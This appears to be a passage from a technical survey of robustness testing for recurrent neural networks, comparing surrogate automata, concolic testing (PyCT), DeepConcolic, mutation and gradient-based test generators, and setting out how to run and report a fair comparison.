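Hong and colleagues ran RAExc on 19 tasks with two networks each and five distances, for 190 combinations. In 142 of them it found a sequence that also changed the network's label, and in 38 it accepted an automaton as faithful and stable. The other 10 were still unresolved after ten rounds. Finished runs took a median of 186 seconds, almost all of it spent on learning.

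Many of the 142 label changes are probably not errors. Under dynamic time warping, (1, 4, 6) and (1, 4, 4, 6) have a distance of 0, but only the first is strictly increasing, so a network that labels them differently is right. All 38 combinations with this distance ended in a label change. The same problem arises when one substitution breaks the pattern the network should recognise.

The only image task was also much simpler than the digit problem of Yu and colleagues. RAExc replaced each row of the image with its average brightness, and the task was to distinguish the digit 1 from all other digits. RAExc's automaton, with four states and one register, was 95.4% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the LSTM.

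### When the surrogate and the network disagree

If the automaton changes its label and the network does not, the tester wastes one run. RAExc discarded 1,837 such sequences in its finished runs and used them to improve the automata. The search misses the failure if only the network changes its label.

Hong and colleagues therefore give only a statistical guarantee about the automaton. The guarantee has two parts, that the automaton agrees with the network on an input and that it gives nearby inputs the same label. With their settings and a 5% error probability for each part, an automaton accepted in a single round satisfies both on at least 89.5% of inputs, with 90% confidence. The inputs must come from the same distribution as the 600 samples. Even when both parts hold for an input, the network may still fail on a nearby one.

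Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further, because a poor automaton gets several chances to pass. Hong and colleagues explain that the error probabilities add up over the rounds. With ten rounds and a 10% error probability in each, their formula gives a confidence of 0. Their proposed correction would restore 90% confidence by raising the sample from 600 to about 1,060 sequences per round, but the experiments used 600.

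### Use in a concolic tester

The papers that introduce RnnVerify, DeepStellar, RAExc and Lin and Hong's verifier do not connect them to a concolic tester, so the combinations below are proposals. RAExc and the method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues already generate candidates from a surrogate and run them on the network, and DeepStellar already uses its map to guide mutation.

Relaxations are best suited to filtering. If the bounds prove that every permitted change to an input is safe, the tester can skip that input, although rounding could still cause failures. Otherwise, the intervals from the forward pass can remove individual formulas from the queue. For example, if a unit's pre-activation at step 5 is at most 2.4 for every permitted input, the branch for values of 3 or more is unreachable. The intervals account for changes to earlier hidden states, whereas PyCT treats those states as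 constants. The filter can therefore reject a formula that PyCT's solver would satisfy with an input that then diverges from the intended path.

Many formulas could be removed from PyCT's queues, since nearly all those it solved in the twelve-hour trial on film reviews were unsatisfiable. The intervals would rule out only some of these, because many contradict an earlier condition on the same path even though the branch itself is reachable. To rule out those as well, the tester would have to recompute the bounds with the path's conditions included, much as Lin and Hong do after a split.

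The backward pass can also supply a test input. When it fails to prove robustness, its linear bound on the difference between two class scores is largest at a known point within the budget. With the coefficients (3, 4) and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that point is the original input shifted by (0.03, 0.04). Testing it takes one forward pass and no solver. If the label stays the same, the point may still be a good starting input for the concolic search.

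An invariant can rule out a target at all time steps at once. If the invariant is that every hidden value stays between −0.2 and 0.2, no sequence of any length can meet a coverage requirement for a value of 0.5. Invariants are a poor source of tests, however, because a satisfiable query returns only one input and one stored state. The tester must still find a sequence that leads to that state, and there may not be one.

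A tester could use DeepStellar's map to choose which formula to solve next, for example by preferring formulas from runs that passed through rare cells. The tester should not use the map to discard formulas, since a transition may be missing only because no training sequence made it.

The concolic tool could run on a register automaton instead of the network. As a program, the automaton consists of if-statements that compare input values with each other and with constants, so its path conditions are linear and every branch affects the label or the stored values. PyCT could explore this program without treating tanh or the hidden state specially, and the tester would run each solution on the real network. RAExc's shortest-path search already finds the nearest label change for a distance it supports. A concolic search would be more useful when the budget includes conditions that this search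 cannot express, such as a limit on the sum of several input values.

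## Judging a test run against other test generators

A concolic test run ends when the tool alters a starting input so that the network labels it differently, runs out of time or runs out of formulas. The tester then has to work out what the result establishes about the network, and whether a method needing less computation would have done as well.

### What each outcome establishes

A label flip confirmed on the original network is a failure only if the original label was right and the correct label has stayed the same. The share-price network of Yu and colleagues classified about 442 of its 502 test sequences correctly (88.04%). PyCT changed the label of 487 of the 502 (97.01%), so at least 45 of the flips started from a wrong label.

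Some of the other flips may be correct. A fixed rule sets the label to "sell" after three daily rises in a row, "buy" after three falls, and "do nothing" otherwise. Suppose the decisive prices are 100, 101, 102 and 103. Lowering 102 to 100.5 interrupts the rise, so the correct label changes from "sell" to "do nothing", and a network that makes the same change is right.

This network also takes 24 input values for each day: four prices and 20 markers for the day's position in the sequence. Changing a marker produces a sequence that no trading record could contain. A tester should therefore vary only the prices and apply the rule to every changed sequence, though few networks come with such a rule.

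A timeout gives no information about robustness. On the digit LSTM, PyCT's successful searches with 32 free pixels took 1,162 seconds on average, so a ten-minute limit would have cut off at least some of them. Recording how far each search got also helps, since some of PyCT's film-review attempts ended before the solver had received a formula.

An empty queue proves that no flip exists within the budget only if all of the following hold:

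- the solver gave a definite answer to every formula;
- the tool never replaced a symbolic expression with a constant;
- the solver's arithmetic matched the program's, including rounding;
- the tool checked every path for a change of label, as well as for new branches.

PyCT's exponential function violates the second condition in every tanh or sigmoid network. When the queue is empty, a tester can check the supposed proof with little computation by running the network on many permitted values of the free inputs, because a single flip refutes it.

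### PyCT against DeepConcolic

Yu and colleagues compared PyCT with one other test generator, DeepConcolic, on two convolutional networks that classify digits. DeepConcolic drew 1,000 test images at random, and PyCT then attacked the same images. PyCT started with one free pixel, chosen by SHAP value, and a limit of ten minutes. If an image kept its label, PyCT tried again with 4, 8, 16 and 32 free pixels. The table gives the cumulative share of images whose label changed.

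| Tool and free pixels | Network with 678 parameters | Network with 2,418 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PyCT, 1 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| PyCT, up to 4 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| PyCT, up to 8 | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| PyCT, up to 16 | 44.7% | 17.4% |
| PyCT, up to 32 | 71.1% | 18% |
| DeepConcolic, all 784 | 7.2% | 1.1% |

DeepConcolic was much faster when it succeeded, averaging 5 and 30 seconds on the two networks, compared with 317 and 526 seconds for PyCT's 32-pixel attempts.

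Yu and colleagues appear to have given PyCT up to five ten-minute attempts per image and DeepConcolic only one, although they describe the attack times as equal. After a single attempt, PyCT was behind DeepConcolic on both networks. It might have done better if it had started with 32 pixels, but they did not test that.

The averages also leave out the time spent on failures. Every failed PyCT attempt ran until the ten-minute timeout. On the smaller network, the total is roughly 660 hours for 711 flips, or 56 minutes per flip. DeepConcolic's ten-minute runs add up to about 155 hours for 72 flips, or more than two hours per flip.

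A shorter time limit reverses this ranking. DeepConcolic's successes took 4.94 seconds on average, so at most five of the 72 can have taken over a minute. With a one-minute limit, it would have found at least 67 flips in under 17 hours, or 15 minutes or less per flip. This supports Yu and colleagues' advice to run DeepConcolic briefly on many inputs and then use PyCT on the rest.

The tools also had different limits on how they could change an image. PyCT could change at most 32 pixels, and Yu and colleagues state no limit on the size of each change. DeepConcolic could change every pixel, and it measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel. A digit with 32 overwritten pixels and a digit with a faint change everywhere are not equally close to the original. DeepConcolic also searched for inputs that increase neuron coverage rather than inputs that flip the label.

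PyCT's search order here is another uncertainty, because Yu and colleagues do not state it. In a separate experiment, they attacked 100 images with a limit of half an hour each. Solving the oldest formula in the queue first changed 53% of the labels on the smaller network and 73% on the larger one. Solving the newest first changed 87% on the smaller network and 59% on the larger one.

The comparison is weak evidence about recurrent networks. Both convolutional networks use ReLU, so PyCT kept the symbolic expressions that it loses at every tanh or sigmoid. DeepConcolic does not accept recurrent networks, so a constraint-based tool for RNNs would have to be compared with other test generators.

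### Mutation and gradient search on LSTMs

One of those competitors is testRNN. Huang and colleagues ran its random mutation and its coverage-targeted mutation on four LSTM models, starting from 200 seeds (original inputs) for each. The table gives the number of generated tests that counted as adversarial and, in brackets, the number of different seeds they came from. All figures are averages over five runs.

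| Task | Tests generated | Random mutation | Targeted mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 (18) | 244 (32) |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 (88) | 367 (97) |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 (190) | 834 (194) |
| Video clips | 10,000 | 3,613 (112) | 4,201 (156) |

Test generators can be compared by the share of tests that are adversarial or by the share of seeds that yield adversarial tests. On digits, targeted mutation produced only 8% more adversarial tests than random mutation, but they came from 78% more seeds. Targeted mutation's success rate was 2.4% of all tests and 16% of seeds. A tester who wants to know how many inputs are vulnerable needs the share of seeds, because thousands of variations on one vulnerable image reveal little about the others.

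Yu and colleagues took their film-review LSTM from testRNN and removed the embedding layer. testRNN's mutation changed the label for almost half of its seeds, while PyCT changed none in its one-hour or twelve-hour attacks. The tests were far from equal, because testRNN could change words anywhere in the review and PyCT could change only a few numbers in the embeddings. Even so, mutation is worth trying before a twelve-hour solver run on this network.

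testRNN counts a changed label as adversarial only if the new input lies within a set distance of the seed. For the digit network, Huang and colleagues list a maximum distance of 0.01, yet they report average changes of 1.18 for random and 1.50 for targeted mutation. The two figures must use different scales, or the limit did not apply. Without knowing which, another tester cannot reproduce the budget.

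RNN-Test uses gradients instead of mutation. Guo and colleagues, who developed it, choose a time step $t$ and look for a change to the input that increases

$$\sum_l \left( h_{t-1}^{\,l} + c_t^{\,l} - h_t^{\,l} \right),$$

where $l$ runs over the layers, $h$ is the hidden state and $c$ the cell state. In an LSTM, a higher cell state normally leads to a higher hidden state. The search tries to raise the cell state and the previous hidden state while lowering the current hidden state, which pushes the network away from its usual behaviour. A second term rewards states that would increase coverage. The gradient of the whole sum with respect to the input gives the direction of the change.

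On an LSTM for digits, RNN-Test found adversarial inputs for 348 of 500 images (69.6%) with hidden-state coverage and 279 (55.8%) with cell-state coverage. Guo and colleagues compare these rates with 1.3% and 3.15% for testRNN, which they copied from an earlier report. The testRNN rates are shares of 2,000 generated tests on a different network, while RNN-Test's are shares of images, and it stops at the first success for each image. Compared with the 16% of seeds in the table above, RNN-Test's lead shrinks from 22-fold to about fourfold, and the networks and permitted changes still differ.

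Random changes can be a strong baseline too. Guo and colleagues also tested a spelling corrector, where random character changes made the output worse in 64.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for the better version of RNN-Test. The gap was much wider on a speech recogniser, at 40.7% for random changes and 100% for RNN-Test.

A comparison should also include a gradient attack aimed directly at changing the label. The attack calculates how each free value affects the difference between two class scores, moves the values in the direction that favours the wrong class, clips them to the permitted range and repeats. It needs no solver and runs in an ordinary machine-learning library.

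Huang and colleagues tested their objection that gradient attacks keep finding the same kind of failure. They compared the directions in which $n$ adversarial inputs $x_i$ differ from their seed $x_0$:

$$\text{Diversity} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \cos(x_i - x_0,\; x_j - x_0).$$

A set of inputs that all differ from the seed in the same direction scores −1, and higher scores mean more variety. With two digits as seeds, testRNN scored −0.277 and −0.289, while the gradient attack scored −0.598 and −0.556. Two seeds are limited evidence, but the objection is reasonable if the tester wants a varied set of failures. It doesn't apply if the tester only wants to know whether any permitted change flips the label.

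The testRNN and RNN-Test results date from 2019 to 2021. Neither set of experiments included a constraint-based tool, so the results show which methods such a tool has to beat but not whether it does.

### A fair trial

Guo and colleagues surveyed coverage-guided testing, found that evaluation practices vary widely, and called for standard benchmarks. Until there is one for recurrent networks, testers each have to design a comparison in which the tools differ only in how they choose new values.

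All tools should start from the same randomly chosen inputs, each of which the network classifies correctly. Every tool should also be allowed to change the same positions. If only one tool received pixels chosen by SHAP value, the trial would mostly measure the benefit of choosing pixels that way. When Yu and colleagues had PyCT vary randomly chosen pixels, it changed 12% of labels on the digit RNN and 2% on the digit LSTM. When it used pixels chosen by SHAP value, it changed 62% and 60%.

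Every tool must also have the same permitted values, and the tester should rerun every tool's candidates on the original network. The tester should choose the search order and other options using separate inputs before the trial. On the digit RNN, PyCT changed 62% of labels when it solved the oldest formula first and 9% when it solved the newest first, so choosing the better result afterwards would give PyCT an unfair advantage.

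Each tool needs one time limit per input that covers all its attempts, including the time spent computing SHAP values, running the network with symbolic tracking, solving, and rerunning candidates. Solver time alone is a poor measure of total running time. With 32 free pixels, PyCT's successful searches on the digit RNN took 762 seconds and solved about 27 formulas on average. At the reported average of 0.32 seconds per formula, solving took about nine of those seconds.

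#### The random-value control

The simplest and most informative competitor draws random permitted values for the same free positions and runs the network on them. PyCT's results suggest that this would do well. Its successful searches with 32 free pixels averaged 1.06 satisfiable formulas for each of the two digit networks, so in at least 94% of them the solver's first solution changed the label, even though the formulas contained no condition on the label. Perhaps almost any large change to those pixels would have changed it too.

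The tester can give this control as many candidates as the solver produced, to check whether the solver chooses better values, or as much time as the solver took, to check whether the solver is worth using. At only 100 network runs per second, the control could try about 76,000 candidates in 762 seconds.

If a fraction $p$ of the permitted settings changes the label, $N$ independent draws find at least one of them with probability

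$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each random draw has probability $p = 0.001$ of changing the label, 3,000 draws find a failure 95% of the time. If $p = 10^{-9}$, even 76,000 draws find one in fewer than one search in 10,000. A solver is worth using in the second case, where few of the permitted settings change the label.

#### A paired test

Because all the tools run on the same inputs, the tester should compare their results input by input. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes. In an invented example with 100 inputs, a concolic tool changed 55 labels and the random control changed 45.

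| Invented example | Random control changes the label | Random control does not |
|---|---|---|
| Concolic tool changes the label | 40 | 15 |
| Concolic tool does not | 5 | 40 |

The 80 inputs on which the tools agree do not help to separate them. The test uses the other 20, of which 15 favour the concolic tool. If the tools were equally good, each of these inputs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

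$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.041.$$

This is modest evidence that the concolic tool does better under these limits. An unpaired test comparing 55% with 45% would give a $p$-value of about 0.16.

The totals alone are not enough to run the test. If the concolic tool had succeeded alone on 35 inputs and the control alone on 25, the totals could still be 55 and 45, but the $p$-value would be about 0.25. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each input. They should also look at the inputs that only the solver flipped, because these are the failures that justify using it.

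On the larger convolutional network, PyCT changed 180 labels and DeepConcolic changed 11. Chance does not explain this gap, however much the two sets of labels overlap, but a significance test cannot correct for the extra attempts or the different budgets.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a constraint-based test of a recurrent network should include:

- the network's size, sequence length and accuracy, and how closely the rewritten program matches the original;
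- how the tester chose the starting inputs, and how many the network classified correctly;
- the free positions, the method of choosing them, the permitted values and the distance measure;
- the solver, the search order, and the time limits per formula and per input;
- every operation that replaces a symbolic expression with a constant;
- the outcome for each input, with confirmed flips, empty queues and timeouts listed separately;
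- the number of satisfiable, unsatisfiable and unknown formulas, and of solutions that left their predicted path;
- the time spent on choosing positions, tracked runs, solving and reruns, including failed attempts;
- the results of the random control and a gradient attack on the same inputs, with the paired counts;
- the failing inputs themselves, in the number format that the network received.
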